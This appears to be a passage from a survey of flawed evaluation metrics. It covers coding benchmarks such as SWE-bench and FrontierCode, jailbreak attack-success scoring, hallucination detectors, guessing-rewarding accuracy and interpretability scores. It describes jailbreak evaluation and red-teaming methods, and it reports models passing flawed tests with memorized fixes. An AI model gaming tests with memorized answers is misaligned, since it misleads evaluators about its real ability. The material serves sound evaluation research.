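*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two ways that tests can pass an incorrect patch. In a coverage gap, the tests never run some of the code the patch affects. In a semantic blind spot, they run the code but accept behavior that is only superficially right. *SWE-ABS* fills coverage gaps by tracing which code a correct patch affects and generating tests for it. To find blind spots, it creates wrong patches that still pass, then writes tests to reject them. The new tests must not depend on details of the developers' own fix, or they would also reject correct patches that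 solve the problem differently.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) used a tool called PatchDiff to flag passing patches that behaved differently from the developers' fix. Because an issue can have more than one good solution, the researchers examined a 30% sample of the flagged patches by hand and judged 22 of them (28.6%) to be wrong. From this they estimated that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 points on average.

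Running every test the developers had written, instead of only the ones chosen for the issue, would have caught just half of the 22 wrong patches. Eight of the 22 were wrong because of extra changes the agent made alongside its main fix.

Even an error of this size can change a leaderboard, where neighboring entries are often close. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding by Yu and others that wrong patches passed on 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. This does not conflict with the 11.0% figure, which is a share of passing patches rather than tasks. According to Zhu and colleagues, inadequate tests made 24% of the top 50 places on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard incorrect.

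### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, may reject a correct patch because it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The models were released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of the patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed.

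The maintainers did not know who had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. METR treated this rate as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and divided each model's merge rate by it. For example, if maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%.

The test score was on average 24 points above the adjusted merge rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison if maintainers are as unpredictable about AI patches as about human ones. That assumption seems reasonable but is hard to check. With or without the adjustment, about half or more of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

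Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. These 24 points therefore include more than wrong patches. The mix of reasons varied by model. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the pass rate rose a lot, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not properly fix the issue. Claude 4 Opus mostly turned failures into patches that worked but were badly written, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality.

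METR asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents because a human contributor would normally have to supply them. But the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the result is about what a test score means rather than the limits of what the models could do. In an earlier study, METR's own staff reviewed patches for only 18 tasks. Those tasks were much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 lines, against about 17 in the new sample, so the two results cannot be compared directly.

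METR also looked at whether the tests exaggerate progress, which would require the gap between test scores and merge rates to grow over time. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test scores. There is strong evidence that SWE-bench Verified scores overstated how often a patch was ready to merge, but only weak evidence that they overstated the rate of improvement.

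### Tests that reject correct patches

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 because it thought the original benchmark was too strict. Some tests rejected correct fixes, and some issues were too vague to solve as the tests required. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The review was mainly meant to remove these flaws, but many remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, usually because the tests rejected work that did what the issue asked:

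| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the issue does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the agent must make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created in their fix. The issue given to the agent doesn't mention this function, so a correct patch that uses another name fails before the tests check its behavior. In another problem, the developers fixed three issues at once, and the tests cover all three, but the agent sees only one.

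The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult, where one would expect more broken tests. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, so agents may have been close to the highest score they could get honestly.

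Some models passed the flawed tests by using memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that is not specified in the issue. The model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter. OpenAI found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions word for word. A pass on a problem with a hidden requirement may therefore mean that the model saw the fix in training.

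METR's results are compatible with OpenAI's audit because the two examined different kinds of failures. When the maintainers in METR's study reviewed the 31 patches that had failed the tests, they found valid patches for only one of 27 issues. METR sampled failures from models of very different strength, and weak models fail mostly because their patches are wrong. OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. As models improve, they solve the fair problems, and broken ones make up a larger share of those left unsolved.

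### Which way the errors run

SWE-bench Verified tends to overstate the ability of weak models, which benefit most when it accepts wrong solutions, and to understate the ability of strong models, which lose most when it rejects correct ones.

A rough calculation suggests that wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted patches cancel out for an agent that can truly solve about half of the problems. It assumes that 16% of problems reject every patch and that the tests on the rest accept one wrong patch in five, a rate that would produce about the 6.4 points of inflation in the 2025 study. An agent that can truly solve 30% of the problems would then score 37%, while one that can solve 90% would score 77%.

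The benchmark therefore probably overstated how many tasks the agents of 2024 solved correctly and understates it for the strongest agents of 2026. The calculation assumes that every agent's wrong patches are equally likely to pass and that no agent has memorized the fixes. Memorization pushes strong models' scores back up, by as much as 6 points for GPT-5.2 if it explains all 31 of that model's suspicious passes.

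If the standard is what a maintainer would merge, METR's results show that scores were too high on average for models up to late 2025. The newest model in that study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and the gap may have closed since, because the later Anthropic models had improved most in code quality.

### The replacement that OpenAI took back

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, also moved its public dashboard to the new benchmark, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

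OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws OpenAI's recommendation of it. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Investigating agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

Many of the faults were the familiar problem of overly strict tests, but some tests were too lenient. The engineers named inadequate tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in only 4.1%. The score of 80.3% also shows that some broken tasks can be passed. If no patch could pass the broken 30% of tasks, the highest possible score would be 70%. At least 10 points of that score must therefore come from broken tasks, where a pass may reflect a lenient test, a lucky guess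 about a hidden requirement, or memory.

OpenAI traces the faults in both benchmarks to their source material. Developers write issues and tests for colleagues who can ask questions, and the tests check one specific change. OpenAI now recommends that experienced programmers write benchmark tasks from scratch.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the question METR asked maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method, and version 2.0 of the benchmark, released that October, keeps most of it. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task.

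For every task, the maintainer writes a list of criteria and marks some of them as blockers, meaning that a patch could not be merged without meeting them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. If it meets them all, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets, including less important ones such as readability. Several kinds of check feed into the score:

| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
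|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Hidden tests |
| Does it break anything or violate the project's formatting rules? | The project's own commands must finish without an error |
| Are the tests that the agent wrote any good? | They must fail on the original, unfixed code |
| Does it change more than it needs to? | Limits on which files and how many lines it may change |
| Is the code well written? | A model grader applies a criterion written in plain language |

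Running the agent's own tests on the unfixed code works like a no-skill baseline. The unfixed code is a solution that does nothing, so a test it passes cannot detect the problem.

To handle cases like `get_annotation`, FrontierCode also has a language model adapt the tests for complex tasks to the names and wording that the agent chose, then runs them as usual. This should reduce strict errors, but a model that edits a test to fit a patch could also remove a genuine requirement. To look for lenient errors, each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with a wrong solution. The author then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the criteria wrongly reject it.

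Mergeability can be a much stricter standard than correctness. In one task, every warning a program prints must go through the function `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program prints the same text either way, but the patch scores zero because the remaining lines would go to the wrong place if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output. A hidden test would have passed this patch, and some reviewers might have approved it with a comment.

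Lu and colleagues report that their checks have an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro's, meaning that they accept far fewer wrong solutions. Elsewhere they give the same 81% for false positives and false negatives combined, so it isn't clear which the figure covers. The company was also assessing its own benchmark.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes larger tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. The reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Version 2.0 also puts more weight on thoroughness, which covers what a good programmer would do without being told. For example, if an issue reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both.

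In the SWE-bench audit, OpenAI counted tests for unmentioned features as a flaw. Such a test is fair if an agent could work out the requirement from the issue and the surrounding code. An agent could find a duplicated bug this way, but not the name of a function that does not exist yet. Many cases will fall in between, where the score depends on the maintainer's judgment.

The table shows launch scores for eight models, along with two that Anthropic published in November (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

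| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
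| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

Version 2.0 separates the models much more clearly than version 1.1. The gap between the best and worst of the eight launch models grew from 11 points to 28, and SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth.

At least 49.1% of the patches must have cleared the blockers to produce a score of 49.1%. The share could be higher because a patch that clears them can still lose credit for style, so the score should not be read as the percentage of patches ready to merge. For example, if the patches that cleared the blockers earned 85% of the available credit on average, they would make up about 58% of all patches. A good human programmer would not necessarily score 100%, given that METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged.

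Small gaps between models also deserve some caution. Models can run at several levels of effort, and Cognition reports each model at its best-scoring level, which slightly favors models with more levels. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest level and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. Fable 5.2 scored lower at its maximum setting, where it cost $44.70 per task, than at the setting below. At a still lower setting, it cost $6.72 per task and nearly matched Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, which cost $12.82.

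Cognition keeps the tasks private to protect the benchmark from the problem that spoiled SWE-bench Verified, where models memorized answers during training. But this also prevents outsiders from auditing the criteria as OpenAI's engineers audited SWE-bench. The research group Epoch AI, which rates benchmarks, labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info".

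## Safety metrics that trivial baselines could satisfy, 2022–2026

Some common rules for scoring model safety have also given high marks to nonsense, blind guesses and untrained networks.

### Refusal phrases

AI companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious crimes, and a jailbreak is a way around that training. Researchers compare jailbreaks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a scoring rule counts the model's reply as compliance. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early studies often used simple string matching, which counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrases such as "I cannot". This method takes little compute and anyone can reproduce it, but a reply can avoid those phrases without helping the attacker.

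| Reply to a harmful request | Does it help the attacker? | String matching |
|---|---|---|
| I cannot help with that. | no | refused |
| Lamp seven of under the the | no | complied |
| (an empty reply) | no | complied |
| Great idea, let's get started! | no | complied |
| I cannot recommend this, but here are the full steps: … | yes | refused |

A model that produced only random words would have an attack success rate of 100%.

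In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared string matching and several other scoring rules with human judgment. They applied 17 jailbreaks to 60 forbidden requests and collected replies from four models. One had no safety training left, so some of the replies were harmful. Five people rated each reply, and the median rating, rescaled from 0 to 1, became the ground truth for 1,361 replies.

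| Scoring rule | Average bias | Average size of error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| GPT-4 Judge, a model grader | +0.208 | 0.262 | 0.157 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT, with a written rubric | +0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

Most of string matching's average error of 0.580 came from scores that were too high, which contributed about 0.53, while scores that were too low contributed about 0.05. The last column compares rankings of the jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The negative correlation means string matching tended to rank jailbreaks higher when people rated them as weak.

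Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less competent as well as more willing. They tested 37 jailbreaks in two settings where refusals could not affect the result, sending harmful requests to a model without safety training and ordinary exam questions to GPT-4o. In both settings, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most. String matching misses this decline because it only checks whether the model refused.

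StrongREJECT, their replacement, measures both. A model grader decides whether the reply is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0. A string of random words also scores 0, because it gets the lowest rating on both scales. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) / 2, or 0.50.

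Most jailbreaks scored much lower under this rule than in the papers that introduced them, but the models were still far from safe. When Souly and colleagues used the most effective jailbreak for each request, the average score was at least 0.95 on all three models they tested. They selected these jailbreaks after seeing the scores, so the average is the highest an attacker could achieve by choosing among the jailbreaks tested.

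StrongREJECT's developers also designed the comparison it won. Mu later tested six newer scoring rules on two sets of human-labeled replies, and StrongREJECT came second on both, with accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and grades the reply on each one, came first with 92.3% and 95.2%. JADES's developers built the first data set but not the second.

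The second set contains 330 replies with no refusals among them, and people judged only 73 to be successful jailbreaks. String matching would probably count nearly all of them as successes, giving an attack success rate close to 100% instead of 22%. Model graders can also misjudge such replies. JailbreakBench's grader, which gives a single overall verdict, was wrong about 35% of the replies it counted as successes. Its accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 78% for a grader that rejects every reply.

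A jailbreak's measured success can depend heavily on the scoring rule. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models, with 50 requests each. One jailbreak succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) under string matching but in only four (2.7%) when a model grader applied StrongREJECT's criteria, which moved it from first place to last. The researchers read one model's 50 replies to this jailbreak and found that 31 only restated the request.

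A third rule, based on a trained classifier, gave that jailbreak 62.7% and another jailbreak zero. The StrongREJECT criteria gave that other jailbreak 37.3%, so neither rule was consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the full set of replies and could not say how often each rule was wrong.

### When attack success rates are comparable

Two attack success rates may measure different things even if the grader makes no mistakes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions for a fair comparison. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and they must estimate them accurately (measurement validity).

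Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one. The paper generated 392 replies to each request with its own method and scored the most promising, but scored only one reply from the established method. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. Comparing the two rates is like comparing one model's pass@392 with another's pass@1, and it can't show which method is better.

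Repeated sampling is also a useful baseline for jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks and, without using any jailbreak, generated 50 replies to each with Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in the comparison. When they counted a request as a success if any reply passed, the success rate was 0.83. The best jailbreak in the comparison had scored 0.88 with about as many attempts, and most had scored below 0.6. A jailbreak that does no better than repeated sampling has not been shown to work, though small differences between these scores mean little because the two studies used different graders.

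Some of that 0.83 may come from grading errors, which also accumulate over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test with 100 replies per request. The success rate was 100% under string matching and 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

Two equally safe systems can also get different scores even when the grader is equally accurate on both. Suppose each system complies with half of all harmful requests, and the grader is right about 80% of the replies from each. For system A, the grader misses 24% of the replies that comply and wrongly counts 16% of the others as compliance. For system B, it misses 10% and wrongly counts 30%. The measured compliance rates are 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. Something like this has happened in practice. The developers of one jailbreak noticed that their graders often mistook a safe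 behavior of Claude 2.1 for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

The requests may not be harmful. One of the 160 asks for tips on using adult dating apps, and no reasonable reading of a company's policy would forbid a model to answer it. Even without a jailbreak, the models in the large comparison complied with 31% to 52% of the requests. One of the comparison's conclusions was that OpenAI's models were especially vulnerable on political activities, where success rates exceeded 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category and found only one that clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

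They recommend defining success before testing, giving every method the same number of attempts, and reporting the grader's error rates separately for each system and jailbreak. These steps are unnecessary when testers only want to know whether a model can produce a particular harmful output, since one real example shows that it can.

### Hallucination detectors and answer length

A hallucination is a false but plausible statement by a language model. Researchers have built detectors that look for signs of uncertainty, such as low word probabilities or answers that change when someone repeats the question. Testing a detector requires labels showing which answers are false. Many researchers got these labels from ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for grading summaries.

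ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, and calculates an F1 from it. Researchers usually labeled an answer a hallucination if it scored below 0.3. Suppose a correct answer of n words contains the whole reference, which has m words. Recall is 1 and precision is m/n, so

ROUGE-L = 2m / (n + m)

If the reference is "Edward Hopper", a correct answer of 11 words scores 0.31 and passes, but one of 12 words scores 0.29 and is labeled a "hallucination". The rule is too strict with long answers, which makes some detectors look better than they are. A detector that only counted words would catch all these supposed hallucinations.

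Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had people check 200 answers. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L labeled as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those that a model grader labeled as hallucinations. The sample deliberately included cases where the two methods disagreed, so both might do better on ordinary answers.

They then scored six detectors with each set of labels. The table shows AUC-ROC, where chance is 0.5, averaged over three sets of questions.

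| Detector | Mistral-7B, ROUGE-L | Mistral-7B, model grader | Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L | Llama-3.1-8B, model grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenscore | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.686 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.765 | 0.638 |
| Perplexity | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.715 | 0.725 |
| LN-entropy | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.547 | 0.617 |
| LogDet | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.520 |

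With the better labels, all six detectors did worse on Mistral's answers, but three did better on Llama's. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers, ranked below Eigenscore on both models under ROUGE-L but ranked first on both with the model grader.

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 45.9%, is for perplexity on one set of questions, where the score fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper divides the difference by the lower score. The usual calculation divides by the original score and gives a drop of 31%. But perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

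Janiak and colleagues also tried answer length as a detector, using the model grader's labels and prompts with five examples. On Mistral, the average length of ten answers scored 0.713, and only semantic entropy scored higher, at 0.732. On Llama, the variation in length scored 0.751, ahead of Eigenscore and eRank but behind three other detectors.

Answer length has some predictive value in this test, because Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer. That makes it a simple baseline that a complex method ought to beat, like the size of the raw signal in the water-plant data, rather than a no-skill baseline. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, so it may have been measuring little besides length.

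When answers were labeled with ROUGE-L, their length could raise a detector's score even if length carried no information about whether they were true. Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which made the answers longer but could not make a true answer false. After four repetitions, AUC-ROC on one set of questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

Better labels may not be enough. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detectors on 12 open models and six collections of text. A baseline that only compared the similarity of texts, without using the model's internal activity, got near-perfect scores, which they attribute to how researchers had built popular test collections. Under controlled conditions, most established detectors performed close to chance. The consistent exceptions were two detectors trained on labeled examples of a model's internal activity,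 one of which was Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

Accuracy gives a wrong answer the same score as no answer. If a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, a guess scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above zero. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and gets four right. The second model scores 64 and the first 60, even though the second gave 36 wrong answers and the first gave none.

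In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They argue that such grading rewards guessing and is one reason hallucinations persist, since developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks. The explanation is plausible, but their evidence is a theoretical argument and this survey. They did not train models under different scoring rules to see whether the guessing stopped.

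They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. With a penalty of k, an answer that is right with probability p earns

p − (1 − p)k

on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, one sets k / (1 + k) equal to t and solves for k:

k = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give 2 for the 75% threshold, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to 67%. With a penalty of 1, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, but the bold one drops to 28.

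Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same and to state the confidence threshold for answering in the instructions, because whether a model should answer depends on the penalty for a mistake. They doubt that separate hallucination tests will change much while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing.

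#### What AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate measures

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer in its benchmark of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 6,000 questions, with instructions to answer only if confident. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

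Under this penalty, a model that never answers scores 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. That ranking is defensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, because most of those models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Leading models have since reached scores of around 50.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

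The rate is the share of incorrect answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it can be very different from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The table shows two made-up models on 1,000 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 200 |
| Incorrect | 150 | 160 |
| Not attempted | 150 | 640 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 20% |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 18% | 44% |

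Model Y has the lower hallucination rate, but someone who gets an answer from it is more than twice as likely to be misled. A model that never answers would have a perfect rate of 0%. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, probably because it declined to answer most questions.

Rates for current models vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The lowest rates in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+.

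The published scores also allow a rough estimate of how often a model gives a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the v1.1 leaderboard, 68%, and a main score of 46, so about 22% of all questions must have drawn a wrong answer. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's main score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply an accuracy of about 59%, with wrong answers to only about 5% of questions. The size of the penalty decides how these two models compare:

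| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | A model that never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | 59 | 0 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 | 0 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 | 0 |

The bottom two rows are probably unfair to both models, since they might have answered fewer questions if the prompt had stated the nine-point penalty for a mistake.

### Interpretability scores on random networks

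Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, splits a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. There are too many features to examine by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages where a feature is active and write an explanation, such as "names of animals". The feature's score depends on how well this explanation predicts where the feature will be active in new text.

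In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the method to language models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, but their features scored about as well as those of trained models.

A likely reason is that even a random network responds differently to different words. If a feature is active only on the word "dog", an explanation that mentions the word will predict its activity well. The high score then correctly measures how easy the feature is to describe, but it is not evidence that the network has learned what a dog is. The untrained fault detector in the water-plant tests did well for a similar reason.

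Sparse autoencoders can still be defended against this result, because trained networks may have more abstract features than random ones, and an average score for how well explanations predict activity would not show the difference. In line with this defense, the paper's title changed from *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, which emphasized the tool, to one about the metrics.

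*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized parts of autoencoders that were applied to trained networks. These partly random autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures, including interpretability. Since the networks had learned real features, the similar scores suggest that training the autoencoder added little that those measures could detect.

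## Why flawed scoring rules stay in use

Researchers have often kept using a scoring rule for years after someone showed that it was flawed. Surveys of published papers give some of the reasons. The most detailed ones cover machine translation, where the standard rule is BLEU. It counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. Many newer rules agree better with human judges than BLEU does, although BLEU, unlike point adjustment, does not give nonsense a near-perfect score.

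*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Of these, 98.8% used BLEU, and 74.3% used neither another automatic rule nor human judges. That share was 82.1% in 2019 and 2020. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 alternatives to BLEU, but 89% of them never appeared in a translation paper at the main language-processing conferences, apart from the papers that proposed them. A lack of alternatives therefore cannot explain why BLEU lasted.

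Text summarization was similar. Its standard rule is ROUGE, a family of word-overlap scores that includes ROUGE-L. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) found that every paper introducing a new summarization model at these conferences in 2021 used ROUGE, and 69% used only ROUGE. Reiter (2022), in *why is rouge so popular*, knew of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts whether a summary is useful in practice.

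### Copied results tables

An author with a new system needs scores for older systems to compare it with. Running the old systems takes time and computing power, so many authors copy the published scores instead. Marie and colleagues found that copying was rare before 2015 but occurred in nearly 40% of papers in 2019 and 2020. An author who copies old scores has to score the new system under the old rule too, and the next author who copies from the resulting table has the same reason to keep that rule.

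Copied scores may not be comparable even if everyone uses the same rule. Marie and colleagues took the output of two translation systems and changed only how they processed the text before calculating BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100:

| Processing of output and reference | Japanese to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 36.6 |
| All letters in lower case | 26.9 | 38.2 |
| Words and punctuation separated, punctuation standardized | 26.8 | 38.5 |
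| The same, with more aggressive separation | 27.8 | 39.5 |

The scores rose by up to 2.9 points although the translations stayed the same. According to Marie and colleagues, most papers would treat a gap of 1.1 points as strong evidence that one system is better.

Copying a score also rules out a significance test, which needs the old system's translations, not just its score. To show why this matters, Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a system's output with a single token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the test found no significant difference between the two versions. Someone comparing copied scores would have seen the gap of nearly seven points but not the test result. The share of papers with a significance test peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016, while copying was spreading, though the survey cannot show that one caused the other.

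### Shared code and its defaults

Researchers who share scoring code also share its settings, often without knowing what they are. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing the passages in which a paper describes earlier work, reports that switching from one ROUGE package to another raised scores by about three points. One package reduces words to their stems by default, so that "runs" matches "running", and the other does not. If two papers use different packages and neither names its own, a reader could mistake the difference in scores for progress.

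Warnings in the code have not prevented such mistakes. Since October 2017, a popular script for calculating BLEU has displayed a warning that its scores depend on how the user splits text into words and are unlikely to be consistent across research groups. Marie and colleagues found that translation papers still often used it. SacreBLEU, a tool released in 2018, standardizes the text processing and prints a signature that records the settings, so anyone can check whether two scores are comparable. Its use grew slowly, and some authors left out the signature or compared its scores with those from other tools.

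### Reviewers and the comparison with prior work

Authors also have to satisfy reviewers. Marie and colleagues cite a 2017 conference review in which the reviewer distrusted a paper because it had "only METEOR results and no BLEU" (METEOR is another translation score). They do not estimate how common such comments are. The suspicion is reasonable, since an author might drop the usual rule to hide a bad result, but it also makes things harder for an author who drops the rule because it is flawed.

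Reviewers can also push authors toward better practice, as when they persuaded the developers of an anomaly detector to report newer scores alongside adjusted F1. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) found that in reviews for ICLR, a major machine learning conference, requests about statistical rigor rose from 2% of reviewers' points in 2020–2022 to 7% for the 2027 conference. Requests about the scope of experiments rose from 13% to 18%. More attention to statistics should make it harder to present noise as progress. More experiments may not help, because an author can satisfy the reviewer by applying the same flawed rule to another data set.

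### How conditions get lost

Point adjustment originally counted an alert only if it did not come too late, but later papers dropped this condition. Something similar happened in medicine. A short 1980 letter reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients given opioids. By 2017, more than 600 publications had cited it, and fewer than 20% of them mentioned the hospital setting. Many authors used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general.

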